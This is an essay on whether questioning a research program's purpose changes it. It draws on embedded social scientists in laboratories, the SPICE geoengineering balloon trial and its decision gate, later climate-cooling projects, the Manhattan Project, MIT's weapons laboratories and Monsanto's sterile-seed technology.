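The student who had chosen the mouse gene then discussed whether a gene is more than a string of chemical letters, how to respond to public concern, and what kinds of moral argument might count against using human DNA. He said he had thought about the issue "subconsciously" but never carefully. But he had already made his choice, so the conversation explained the decision without changing it.

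The same student had ordered a synthetic gene from a supplier but did not quite see himself as a synthetic biologist. To him the term meant building a cell from scratch, which he thought might take another twenty years. Schuurbiers pointed out that twenty years earlier, people would probably not have predicted that ordering a gene would become routine. The student then said that one would have to think about "the use, or the goal", that scientists should not go on to make synthetic higher organisms, and that more regulation would be needed. He was now thinking about where his field was heading, but he also compared the technology to a knife, which people can use for good or bad. That comparison is a familiar way of leaving the question of purpose to somebody else.

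The longest-running discussion was about who benefits from research. All eight students said in their first interviews that society does, but they were much less sure that it benefited from their own work. One student in Tempe saw no significant contribution from his project, except perhaps a slight and indirect one. When Schuurbiers pressed them, the students argued, much as Vannevar Bush had, that the uses of basic research are too hard to predict for anyone to direct it. Yet most of their projects depended on private money and had to deliver practical applications.

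He asked them how an investor should choose between two projects if the benefits are impossible to predict. A Tempe student answered that politicians should decide, because they speak for the people. When asked what would happen if most people rejected genetic modification, the student said he would probably not quit his job but might "find a different approach", then admitted he did not know.

Schuurbiers reports that the students came to see a contradiction, since any way of choosing between projects seemed to require some judgment about their usefulness. They conceded this a little too easily, because Weinberg's internal criteria, for example, would let a funder compare how ready two fields are for progress without forecasting any uses. But the students had begun to question an argument they had relied on without examining it, which is a fair example of second-order reflection.

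Schuurbiers concedes that the value of these second-order discussions lay more in the reflection itself than in directly observable changes in practice. The students told him that neither their ethics courses nor funders' ethical requirements had given them a similar experience. One suggested that every doctoral project might have an outsider whose only task was to ask why, and whether the student could do things differently.

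The study cannot show how much of this the method caused. It involved only eight students, and the man who held the conversations also judged their effects. He does not report how the comparison group's answers changed over the 12 weeks. The four students he worked with may have been polite about someone they had come to know well.

The students became more willing to discuss wider questions once they found that the conversations helped their own work, and Schuurbiers thinks second-order reflection may depend on this. Helping with the work can win an outsider trust, but the need to keep that trust is a reason to hold back criticism. Schuurbiers was a guest in the laboratory, and he acknowledges that a guest cannot let criticism spoil good relations with the hosts.

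### A company and a wider program

Flipse and colleagues tried the method on five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company, who were developing a microbe to make a product from renewable materials instead of oil. Because DSM was a business, they discussed the economic side of each decision as well as the technical and social sides. At the start, the project's lead geneticist could not think of any ethical or social issue he had met at work in the past year. Three months later, he mentioned the aim of a greener process and objections to genetic modification.

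DSM's business managers had stopped him from presenting his research at a conference. By the end of the study he had permission to speak, and he attributed this to the company's need to convince the market that its process was greener. The embedded researcher had also raised the matter with executives, so it is hard to say what led to the change.

At first, four of the five participants saw this kind of reflection as an extra, but by the end all five called it part of their job. They became better at describing the project's social purpose and at using it to persuade managers. But the changes that Flipse and colleagues list, such as a symposium on communicating results, did not alter the company's goal.

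The Delft and Tempe studies were two of the 20 in the Socio-Technical Integration Research program, which Fisher led and NSF funded. Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories, nearly always in different countries. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) report that researchers often began by denying that they made decisions. The director of one laboratory said, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" when he looked at what he had been doing.

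Some laboratories also changed what they did. A researcher studying whether tiny particles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates got more revealing results when he switched from the wet cycle to the dry one. The idea had come up in a conversation with the embedded student. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

One case came closer to questioning the purpose of the research. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, noticed that an American laboratory was justifying its long-term work with two contradictory visions of the future. When she told the group, the director accepted that there might be a tension and suggested that it could soon be time to reconsider the research agenda. This is more promising than a student's change of mind because a director can act on such doubts.

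Fisher and Guston were reporting to the program's own funder, so their examples probably overrepresent successes. They also gave two versions of one story. After talking to an embedded student, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials out with ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste, which the group could not settle. In the first version, in *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2011), he said meanwhile that the whole discussion might have been a "waste of time". The version they gave a year later puts this complaint before the change in his habits, so it reads as early scepticism that he soon overcame. In both versions he came to agree that such talks can bring policy problems to light.

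There is a little evidence about which changes last. A year and a half after the Tempe study, the laboratory's director said that some had lasted and others had not. He suggested that the lasting ones were those connected to a student's own reasons for doing the research.

### Questioning the people who set the purpose

Doctoral students are convenient to question, but they rarely decide what a laboratory is for. The Tempe student with too many lines of research said the first had been his supervisor's idea, and the students generally accepted that private investors' expectations limited their freedom.

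In a commentary on the Delft and Tempe studies, Wynne praises the method but argues that it has to extend beyond the laboratory. By the time an experiment begins, funders have decided which work to support and on what conditions, and companies have made clear what they hope to get from it. If only the people at the bench reflect on their goals, the direction of research may not change.

Wynne suggests working outwards from the laboratory. Each laboratory would identify the organisations that matter most to its work, and perhaps some that ought to matter but have never had a say. The outsider would then ask the most important ones, such as research councils and industrial sponsors, to go through similar questioning. Wynne expects some to refuse or evade the questions, and wants researchers to record this too. He admits that questioning these organisations will be harder than working with students,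 because they are more openly political and may not feel free to question their own aims.

BBSRC is his example of a funder that did change. After the dispute over GM crops, it broadened its crop research and brought in new users. Scientists on committees made these choices, which affected the questions and experiments that laboratories took up. This supports his view that funders have more influence over purpose than students do. But BBSRC was responding to protest, so the case does not show that a friendly weekly conversation would have had the same effect. The next section describes a later British project on cooling the climate, in which questions about purpose did reach the funder.

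### When the outsider has no power

In 2003 the US Congress told the country's nanotechnology program to integrate research on social, ethical and environmental concerns into its work "insofar as possible", but did not explain how. The following year the Cornell NanoScale Facility, which provides equipment and expert help to people building very small devices, hired a social scientist. In *Caring for nanotechnology*, Viseu (2015) describes her three years in the job.

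She hoped to study how the facility worked and to develop new kinds of research with its staff. They introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", although she was not an ethicist. She spent three nights learning to make nanoscale structures, and her colleagues became friendlier. Then one of them told her that the director was delighted and would list her training in the annual review as public outreach.

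Her advice had little effect. When the staff planned training videos for their machines, she proposed asking users what they found difficult. After an awkward silence, a manager said they could perhaps talk to users who were "accommodating". She and her supervisor sent students two articles, one on laboratory politics and one arguing that social issues should emerge from research instead of from a list drawn up beforehand. The director disliked both and compared them to teaching the language of mathematics instead of teaching that two and two make four. Reports to NSF gave most prominence to a website with a database of publications, which she had opposed because other groups were already building better ones.

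Viseu concludes that such posts are "designed to fail" if the aim is to open science to new questions, because the host wants someone to take care of ethics without disturbing anything. She was junior, worked alone and was paid by the organisation she was studying. The director told her there was "only one of you" because 95% of the budget went on infrastructure.

This is her account, and the director might tell it differently. The facility existed to serve its users, and nobody seems to have agreed what the job was before she started. But other researchers, mainly women, told her about similar experiences. She says people usually describe these failures at conferences rather than publishing them, which would make the published record too favourable. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, which draws on more than 48 researcher-years in synthetic biology, likewise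 says that scholars have written much less about the everyday struggle to change these relationships than about new approaches.

A better-known collaboration broke down at SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre led from the University of California, Berkeley. In 2006 NSF made its grant conditional on an ethics component, but neither NSF nor the scientists were clear about what this should be. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett took it on. They wanted to help shape the research from the start, rather than comment on its consequences after the biologists had finished, and to ask whether it would help people flourish, by which they meant a life with well-being, dignity, friendship and justice.

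Others at the centre still expected a conventional study of ethical, legal and social implications. In a review of Rabinow and Bennett's book *Designing Human Practices*, Balmer and Bulpin describe several causes of the breakdown, including individual stubbornness, the way the centre divided its money and NSF's management of the grant. Bundschuh, another reviewer, notes that the social scientists had to understand the biologists' work, but the biologists felt no duty to understand theirs. Viseu writes that Rabinow and Bennett were the only participants who depended entirely on the centre for funding.

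Accounts differ on how Rabinow left SynBERC. Viseu writes that the centre dismissed him, while a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, says he resigned amid complaints that SynBERC was doing too little to prevent a biological disaster.

Rabinow and Bennett may have made things harder for themselves. Balmer and Bulpin admire their ideas but found the book difficult, and complain that it ignores much of what other scholars had learned about working with scientists. The failure also affected people who weren't involved, as some scientists began to use Rabinow's name as shorthand for their worries about letting social scientists into synthetic biology.

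Viseu recommends hiring teams of social scientists instead of one or two people, paying them from a budget that the host does not control, letting them set their own agenda, and having other social scientists judge their work. She would also like the grants to be awarded by a separate body, modelled loosely on the ethics program of the Human Genome Project. These changes would make it safer to criticise the host, but they might make it harder to win researchers' trust, since the students in Delft and Tempe opened up to someone who spent hours in the laboratory every week and helped with their experiments. A funder can require a laboratory to let outsiders in but cannot make anyone listen to them, as was the case at Cornell, where NSF had asked for cooperation with social scientists, and at SynBERC, where it had asked for an ethics component.

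## Asking at a decision gate: the SPICE balloon trial and later projects

A funder has more influence over researchers if it holds back part of their money until they have answered its questions. Companies that develop new products have long done this with stage gates, which are points where a project must meet set criteria before it can continue. A firm designing a pump, for example, might split the work into design, prototype and factory trial, and managers would decide at the end of each stage whether to pay for the next. Later stages usually cost more, so the gates limit how much the firm can lose on a bad idea.

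A company's criteria are mostly technical and commercial, such as whether the pump works and whether anyone will buy it. In 2011 British research councils adapted the method for SPICE, the project on cooling the climate that helped to shape the AREA framework. They still made funding depend on the criteria, but replaced the commercial ones with criteria about safety, the possible uses of the research and what people outside the project thought of it.

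### The project and its balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth, as volcanic eruptions can. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for two years. The method is a form of solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight to counteract global warming. It would leave greenhouse gases in the air and might disturb the weather in countries that never agreed to it. If the spraying stopped abruptly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures would rise fast. Critics also fear that the prospect of a cheap fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

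The project came out of a 2010 "sandpit", a workshop at which researchers devise projects together while a director and several mentors act as referees. It received £1.6 million, mostly from EPSRC (Cressey, in *Canceled*). One group would look for the best particles, another would model their effects on the climate, and engineers would work out how to get them into the stratosphere. The engineers had in mind a 20 km hose held up by a giant helium balloon. To check their computer models, they wanted to fly a 1 km version over a deserted field and pump about 150 litres of water through it.

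Phil Macnaghten, who co-wrote the framework, later told an American workshop that this test could be described as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire or as Britain's first field trial of a climate engineering technology (Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*). A safety check is enough only if the test is described in the first way.

### Five criteria

The councils would fund the balloon test only if it passed the gate. EPSRC asked Macnaghten to chair the panel, which consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from a civil society organisation and two social scientists. It met in June 2011. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) lists the criteria in full. They are shortened here and given with the panel's verdicts.

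| What the team had to show | Verdict, June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and its main risks are known, managed and acceptable | Passed |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on this | Pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them as more becomes known | Pending |
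| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Pending |

The three pending criteria drew on the framework's four dimensions. The panel let preparations continue but wanted a plan for communicating with the public, a fuller review of the risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering, and more discussion with interested groups.

The team had already met half of the last criterion. At the councils' request, researchers from a sister project had held workshops for the gate (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011, *Public engagement on geoengineering research*). Thirty-two members of the public met for a day and a half in Cardiff, Norwich or Nottingham. Recruiters had told them only that they would discuss responses to climate change. On the first day they learned about several kinds of geoengineering, and on the second they drew up their own questions about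 the balloon and put them to a SPICE engineer.

Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. They wanted to know why the researchers and funders had chosen this line of work. One thought it might waste a lot of money to test a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked. Participants also wanted the councils to explain how geoengineering fitted into their wider plans for climate change research. The engineer could hardly answer that for the councils, and the decision gate did not require anything of them.

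The third criterion mentions "purpose", but only as something the team must explain clearly, so a team with a poor purpose could pass if it explained that purpose well. None of the five criteria covers who stood to gain, what else the money could do, or whether anyone should develop this technology. EPSRC similarly asked the panel to make sure that the researchers could carry out the test "safely and responsibly" and respond to concerns, which takes for granted that the test is worth doing.

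### Postponement

In September 2011 the team announced that the balloon would fly within months, although three criteria were still open. EPSRC consulted Macnaghten and postponed the test that same month. At least 50 campaign groups and other organisations signed a letter demanding that the government and EPSRC cancel the project. They argued that the project would make Britain look as if it was "not negotiating in good faith to reduce emissions".

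Whether the letter or the decision to postpone came first affects how much credit the gate deserves. University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study about Macnaghten's work, describes the letter before the decision. The project's leader, the volcanologist Matthew Watson, wrote on his blog that EPSRC had decided before the letter arrived, and that it wanted to give the team time to finish its discussions with outsiders (Watson (2011)). Watson was closer to the events, but earlier criticism could still have influenced EPSRC, because newspapers and television had been reporting on geoengineering since at least June.

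During the delay the team interviewed 29 people, including 12 from environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 scientists, and held a workshop for 15. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports that these people largely agreed that the test posed no direct risk to the environment but was contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one said. Another described the balloon as "the imaginary made real".

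The team had chosen the interviewees for their critical but constructive views, so they can't represent the public. The interviews are still good evidence that a project can satisfy every safety rule without addressing the main objection to it. University ethics committees had also approved the test.

### The patent

About a year into the project, team members learned the details of a patent application for a way to carry particles into the stratosphere by balloon. Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit, had filed it before anyone proposed SPICE. The application also named two Cambridge engineers, Chris Burgoyne and Hugh Hunt, one of SPICE's investigators (Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*).

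Davidson told Cressey that EPSRC was well aware he might have intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. Tim Kruger, another mentor, knew that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities but didn't know about the patent application, and was unhappy when he found out. Kirsty Kuo, an engineer on the team, wrote in The Conversation that the funders knew of the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the grant. Nobody accused the inventors of acting improperly, but the councils began an outside investigation.

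If Kuo is right, the funders knew at the start a fact that bears directly on the project's purpose, and then designed a gate with no question about it. Participants in the synthetic biology dialogue had asked researchers such a question a year earlier.

Hunt thought the fuss was odd, because engineers routinely patent their work. He said the inventors expected no revenue and would put any they received in a trust for climate charities. He would have been much more worried if an oil company had patented the technology first. Stephen Salter, an engineer at Edinburgh who had long worked on geoengineering, pointed out that a patent does not prevent research, and that this one mentioned solid particles whereas SPICE would have used water. *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (Carana, 2012), the email discussion that includes Salter's objections, also quotes the Harvard physicist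 David Keith, who thought it dangerous to let anyone privatise these technologies.

Salter was probably right that the patent was no practical obstacle. But the SPICE partners had promised to publish their results and not to profit from them, and the patent application made that promise harder to believe. One person the team interviewed said the balloon was no longer just a balloon once a patent tied it to geoengineering.

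### Cancellation, and who gets the credit

In May 2012 the partners agreed to call off the balloon test. Watson gave his own reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. No international rules existed for such research, and even a harmless demonstration felt "somewhat premature" to him, though many colleagues disagreed. The patent application had also caused him and others "significant discomfort". Both matters would take time to discuss, and the test was losing its value as the project neared its end. Another postponement would therefore amount to cancellation.

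Hunt put more weight on the funder. EPSRC had told the team not to spend the money until it gave the go-ahead, and after a long wait the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, the climate scientist who directed the sandpit, agreed that the project never passed the gate and that this was reason enough to postpone the test. Pidgeon and colleagues blame the patent above all.

People connected with the framework give the gate a larger role. A University of Durham case study states that applying the framework "led to the withdrawal" of the trial. Universities submit such case studies to a national assessment that affects their funding, so they have a strong reason to claim influence. The framework's three authors were also involved in the events. Macnaghten chaired the gate, Richard Owen helped to run it, and Jack Stilgoe worked with the SPICE team. They therefore knew the events well but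 were judging their own work.

The accounts can be reconciled. The panel asked for more work but never ruled against the test. During the resulting delay, the patent and the lack of international rules came to seem more serious. Because the project had a fixed end date, the delay and these concerns were enough to stop the test. The balloon would probably have flown in October 2011 if there had been no gate. Even with the gate, the team might have met the remaining criteria and flown it in 2012 had it not been for the patent.

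The gate helped to stop the balloon trial, the most visible part of SPICE, but the councils kept funding the rest of the work on the same idea, including the research on particles, the climate modelling and most of the engineering. Hunt's group flew kites to test how wind affects a string, although Kuo called the loss of the balloon data a significant challenge. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's study of geoengineering, would have liked to see the test but described it as an "optional extra" to more important science.

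### Why the gate came too late

Macnaghten and Owen reviewed the process in *Nature* in November 2011, while the test was still on hold. They wrote that the councils should have had the framework in place before anyone conceived the project, that the team should not have announced a date before meeting the criteria, and that the social research needed earlier support. Watson broadly agreed. He thought social scientists should have been at the sandpit and that the team had needed clearer warning of the gate.

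By the time the panel met, the councils had already chosen solar geoengineering, a team and a method of delivery, so questioning those choices at the gate could lead only to awkward conversations. Somebody could have asked earlier, at the sandpit, what £1.6 million would achieve if spent on removing carbon dioxide from the air instead, or why engineers should work on a hose before climate scientists knew whether the particles would do more good than harm. The sandpit did fund the sister project, which was to compare different kinds of geoengineering.

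Watson could answer one of the harder questions about purpose, which is what would make the work pointless. He told the *Guardian* that projects like SPICE would be much less relevant if politicians came back from the climate talks in Durban, South Africa, with a legally binding agreement on meaningful cuts in emissions. A funder could have listed such an agreement in the grant as a reason to review the project. Hunt, by contrast, expected someone to use geoengineering eventually because it would be cheap, with or without international agreement, and wanted sensible research done before a crisis. Wellcome defended SynHG in much the same way, but the argument is stronger for geoengineering, since a country could suffer from someone else's attempt to cool the climate and would want to understand what was happening.

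A more basic objection is that a gate based on purpose penalises researchers who are honest about theirs. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo compare SPICE with E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation from around the same time. E-PEACE's results were clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not describe it as geoengineering, and they attracted less attention than the SPICE team. A scientist who has watched both projects might conclude it is safer to describe their next project as basic climate science.

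Two geoengineering researchers, Edward Parson and David Keith, proposed to avoid the problem with physical limits. Experiments too small to affect the environment would go ahead freely, and those above a higher limit would be banned. Such limits are predictable, and researchers can't easily get around them by changing a project's title. But SPICE would have fallen well below the lower limit, and people still objected because they were thinking about what would follow the balloon trial. In his 2023 talk, Macnaghten warned that the language of physical thresholds can mislead, and that it is hard to separate rules for research from questions about deployment.

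### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) went further than SPICE in that its leaders, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, hoped eventually to release particles. They planned to drop up to about two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk dust from a balloon about 20 km up and measure how it behaved. Harvard and private donors paid for the work, so no public funder had to approve it. In 2019, several years after the scientists proposed the experiment, Harvard appointed an outside committee to advise on its science, safety, finances, legal position and public engagement.

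The most direct questions about purpose came from people with no formal role. The team wanted to test its balloon and equipment at Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021, without releasing anything. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to complain that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public. They also rejected the project's aim, arguing that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic effects and would distract from cutting emissions, so they saw no acceptable reason to carry out the experiment in Sweden or anywhere else.

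The committee advised Harvard to postpone the flight until the team had held discussions in Sweden, and Harvard agreed. The Swedish company that was due to launch the balloon also withdrew. In March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the project, which had made no flights. The letter clearly contributed to the postponement, but the project ended three years later, after Keith had moved to Chicago and Keutsch had turned to other research. The committee had responded to the complaint about consultation, which meetings could in principle resolve, but had not decided whether the experiment's purpose was acceptable.

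### ARIA's climate cooling programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since funded far more of this work than the research councils did through SPICE. Its Exploring Climate Cooling programme has £56.8 million to find out whether such methods could ever be "feasible, scalable, safe, and governable", according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). Five of the projects ARIA announced in May 2025 included plans for small outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice and brightening clouds with sea spray. Hunt leads another of the five, which would carry tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon, expose them there and bring them back.

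ARIA did several things earlier than its predecessors. It published its reasons for the programme before it chose the projects, required an environmental assessment and local consultation before any outdoor trial, and appointed an outside committee to oversee the work. Its main reason, like Hunt's, is that governments may one day face a decision about cooling the climate and will need independent evidence. This purpose is clear, and someone could check whether the programme produces such evidence. However, ARIA had settled on it before consulting local people. They can comment on a trial near their homes, but the question of whether Britain should research climate cooling at all affects more people than those consulted.

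ARIA also pays for research on governance. In one project, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties in three simulated crises over the use of stratospheric particles. None of the three groups could agree on rules. Players representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often overlooked the scientists in the room. The exercises can't predict what real governments would do, but they suggest that waiting for international rules before field trials, as Watson wishes, could take a very long time.

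In its account of this work, ARIA asks who decides, who controls the technology and on what conditions. These are mostly process questions in the terms of the 2013 table. People can study them thoroughly without reconsidering the reason for the programme, which was still running in November 2026.

### Private money

A funder's decision gate can't restrain people who don't need the funder's money. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which then said it would ban such experiments. Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million from investors in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. Its investors presumably asked what they would gain, but they had no duty to ask whether the public wanted the product or what the alternatives were. Stardust's business depends on owning the technology,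 which seems a larger concern than the one patent application in SPICE.

The field has also become more respectable. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a closed three-day summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, organised by the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. The attendees remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding for solar geoengineering research. Ending public funding would at least settle the question of purpose before any project begins, but would also leave more of the research to private companies.

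### When a gate should come, and what power it needs

One gate just before an experiment is not enough. Supporters of the Oxford Principles, a set of rules for geoengineering that includes treating it as a public good, want a gate at every stage from the first concept to deployment (REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*). The first gate is the most useful for asking about purpose. It should come before the funder invites proposals, while the funder can still choose a different technology or none. The funder should have to answer at this gate because it chooses the field. Reviewers at later gates can then check whether the original reason still holds, for instance after a new climate agreement or the development of a cheaper way to remove carbon dioxide.

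A panel at an early gate faces Collingridge's dilemma of control: a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change. The panel might therefore reject something valuable. A funder can reduce this risk by starting with inexpensive computer studies and setting stricter requirements as projects grow. It should also consider how the results could be used, because screening proposals by title alone will mostly catch researchers who are candid about their aims.

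The panel needs the power to refuse funding for a whole line of research, including indoor work. It should know about patents and financial interests before the grant begins, and its members' reputations should not depend on the project or the framework. It should decide by a deadline and publish its reasons, because when a funder neither approves nor refuses a project, people can't tell why it ended. For privately funded trials, only a government can provide an equivalent, by requiring a permit that depends on more than safety.

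## Judging whether the question changed a research program

People who were close to SPICE still disagree about why the balloon never flew. Almost every claim that questions about purpose changed a line of research leads to a similar dispute, because several things usually happen at once and the best-informed witnesses have reputations to protect. Four questions help to judge such claims.

- What changed? A program can change its goal, its method, its pace or only its paperwork. Researchers who drop one experiment but keep the aim have changed the method. If the same people carry on with the same work under a new name or owner, only the paperwork has changed.
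- What was the cause? People who doubt a project's purpose think that it is not worth doing or that it serves the wrong people. Others like the aim but stop because they fear an accident, bad publicity or a loss of money.
- What would probably have happened anyway? Some projects would have failed or run out of money without any questions. The best evidence is what the decision makers had planned before anyone objected, and what became of similar projects that nobody questioned.
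- Did the work resume later or elsewhere? A sponsor may wait until the protest fades, or hire someone else.

The causes often overlap. Employees may doubt a project's purpose while their managers give way only because they fear losing staff. The doubt is still a cause, but its effect may end when the pressure does. The judgement also depends on whether it concerns a scientist, an organisation or a whole field, since a physicist can permanently give up weapons research without delaying the weapon.

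### The atomic bomb after Germany's failure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. Fear of Germany also brought in the project's other European scientists, according to IEER's *Always the Target*. In March 1944 Rotblat heard Leslie Groves, the general in charge, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat's reason for joining no longer held, so he asked to leave and stopped working on the bomb.

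Rotblat's departure could hardly influence anyone else, because the laboratory's security chief insisted that he keep his reason secret. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he agreed to pretend that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race to build a bomb.

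The most common reason Rotblat's colleagues gave him for staying on the project was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes a franker explanation from Victor Weisskopf, the physicist who later argued with Weinberg about funding. Weisskopf had secretly hoped that the bomb would prove impossible, but his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in the daily work and focused on finishing the job. He was later disappointed that he had never even thought of quitting.

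Robert Wilson, who ran the research division at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, did get people to discuss the question. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had warned Wilson that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but Oppenheimer attended and dominated it.

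The scientists decided to continue working on the bomb. In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1982), Wilson explains that governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. The scientists thought it would be dangerous to plan the peace without knowing about the bomb, and suspected that the military would keep it secret unless someone demonstrated it.

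This was second-order reflection. It gave the scientists a new reason to continue, but much of that reason soon no longer applied either. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test, and work on the bomb continued at full speed.

The government had never relied on the scientists' original reason. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes minutes from May 1943 that show a military committee already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target. In March 1945 Groves recorded an agreement that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". That June seven scientists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Within days Oppenheimer's advisory panel answered that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

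Questions about purpose led Rotblat to spend the rest of his career applying physics to medicine, but they did not change the Manhattan Project's goal, method or pace.

### MIT and its missile laboratory

Two special laboratories accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent on research in the 1969 financial year, according to Time's *Universities*. The Instrumentation Laboratory built guidance systems, including those for the Apollo moon missions and Poseidon, a submarine missile with several warheads. Lincoln Laboratory worked on radar and missile defence. Students and professors who opposed the Vietnam War asked why a university was doing such work, and on 4 March they called on researchers to stop for a day and discuss it.

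MIT then gave a panel of 22 people, including Weisskopf and the linguist Noam Chomsky, several weeks to question the laboratories' staff. Jonathan Kabat, a graduate student on the panel, asked whether weapons research in itself fed the arms race. Staff replied that industry or the military would do the work if MIT stopped, but would do it less well. The panel also heard that research on multiple warheads would continue at Raytheon and General Electric, at a higher cost.

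The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories, move them towards civilian problems and end the Poseidon work at once. MIT set up a committee to judge new contracts, and its criteria included the national importance of the problem and possible civilian uses. Some laboratory staff called it the "morals committee". As written, the committee's criteria were a better test of purpose than those of the SPICE panel, which only asked the team to explain its purpose clearly.

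But MIT did not have the money to carry out the plan. The Defense Department paid for much of the research, and MIT's president, Howard Johnson, warned that the university might have to give up the laboratories if it could not find other funds (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). Some protesters were already calling the plan a fraud, a charge the Instrumentation Laboratory's new director denied (Sternhell, 1969, *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*). Protests continued, the laboratory's staff resisted, and the committee was often deadlocked.

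In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the Instrumentation Laboratory. He did not think the university had the right to damage the laboratory with restrictions that neither it nor its contractors would accept. In 1973 the laboratory became an independent non-profit company named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper.

Draper continued its missile work. Bridger quotes the historian Stuart Leslie's verdict that "nothing had changed except on paper". Draper's annual report for 1979 described guidance for strategic weapons as its principal endeavour, and more than 300 MIT students worked or studied there that year (Wiltshire, in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*).

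The separation may even have worked against the protesters' aims. Chomsky had wanted MIT to keep the Draper laboratory and restrict what it did, because an owner can refuse a contract. After 1973 MIT could no longer refuse Draper's contracts. MIT did keep Lincoln, which took up some research on health and energy in the 1970s. But by the early 1980s about a quarter of Lincoln's budget came from President Reagan's missile defence program, and in 1986 MIT's provost, John Deutch, admitted that the plan to broaden Lincoln's work had failed.

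Something similar happened at Stanford, where the faculty effectively banned secret research on campus in April 1969. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that one of the affected laboratories closed and 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation that the university was also giving up.

A much smaller group at MIT had more success. In 1966 the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in research contracts, all from defence sponsors and all for work on missile re-entry or space travel. After months of meetings, its staff decided that this was out of balance. They applied what they knew about moving gases and liquids to smog, chimney smoke, bladder infections and removing salt from seawater. By 1969 their contracts had doubled in value, and only 35% of the money came from defence. That works out at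 about $210,000, so they had cut their military work by roughly a third and added about $390,000 of other work.

Ronald Probstein, who described the change at the March protest, said that outside funders had rejected many of the group's proposals. Still, its members could decide what to propose, and their skills were useful for other problems. It was harder for a large laboratory built around missile guidance to choose its own projects or apply its skills elsewhere. In March 1970 Probstein's colleague Ascher Shapiro argued for separating the special laboratories from MIT, because converting them would only increase competition for scarce civilian money.

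### Monsanto and sterile seeds

Many farmers in poor countries save part of each harvest to sow the following year. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, patented a way to modify crops so that their seeds would not grow. Farmers who planted them would have to buy new seed every season. Critics called the technology Terminator. Monsanto would have acquired it through a planned merger with Delta & Pine Land.

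In the summer of 1999, Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, told Monsanto's board that it was easy to see how a seed company would benefit from sterile seed but much harder to see what a farmer would gain. The directors had expected a friendly speech because his foundation had spent more than $100 million on public research into GM crops. He told them that the possible harm to poor farmers outweighed any social benefit from protecting the technology. *Genetically Modified Crops*, which summarises his address, lists giving up sterile seed among the steps that would make plant biotechnology more acceptable.

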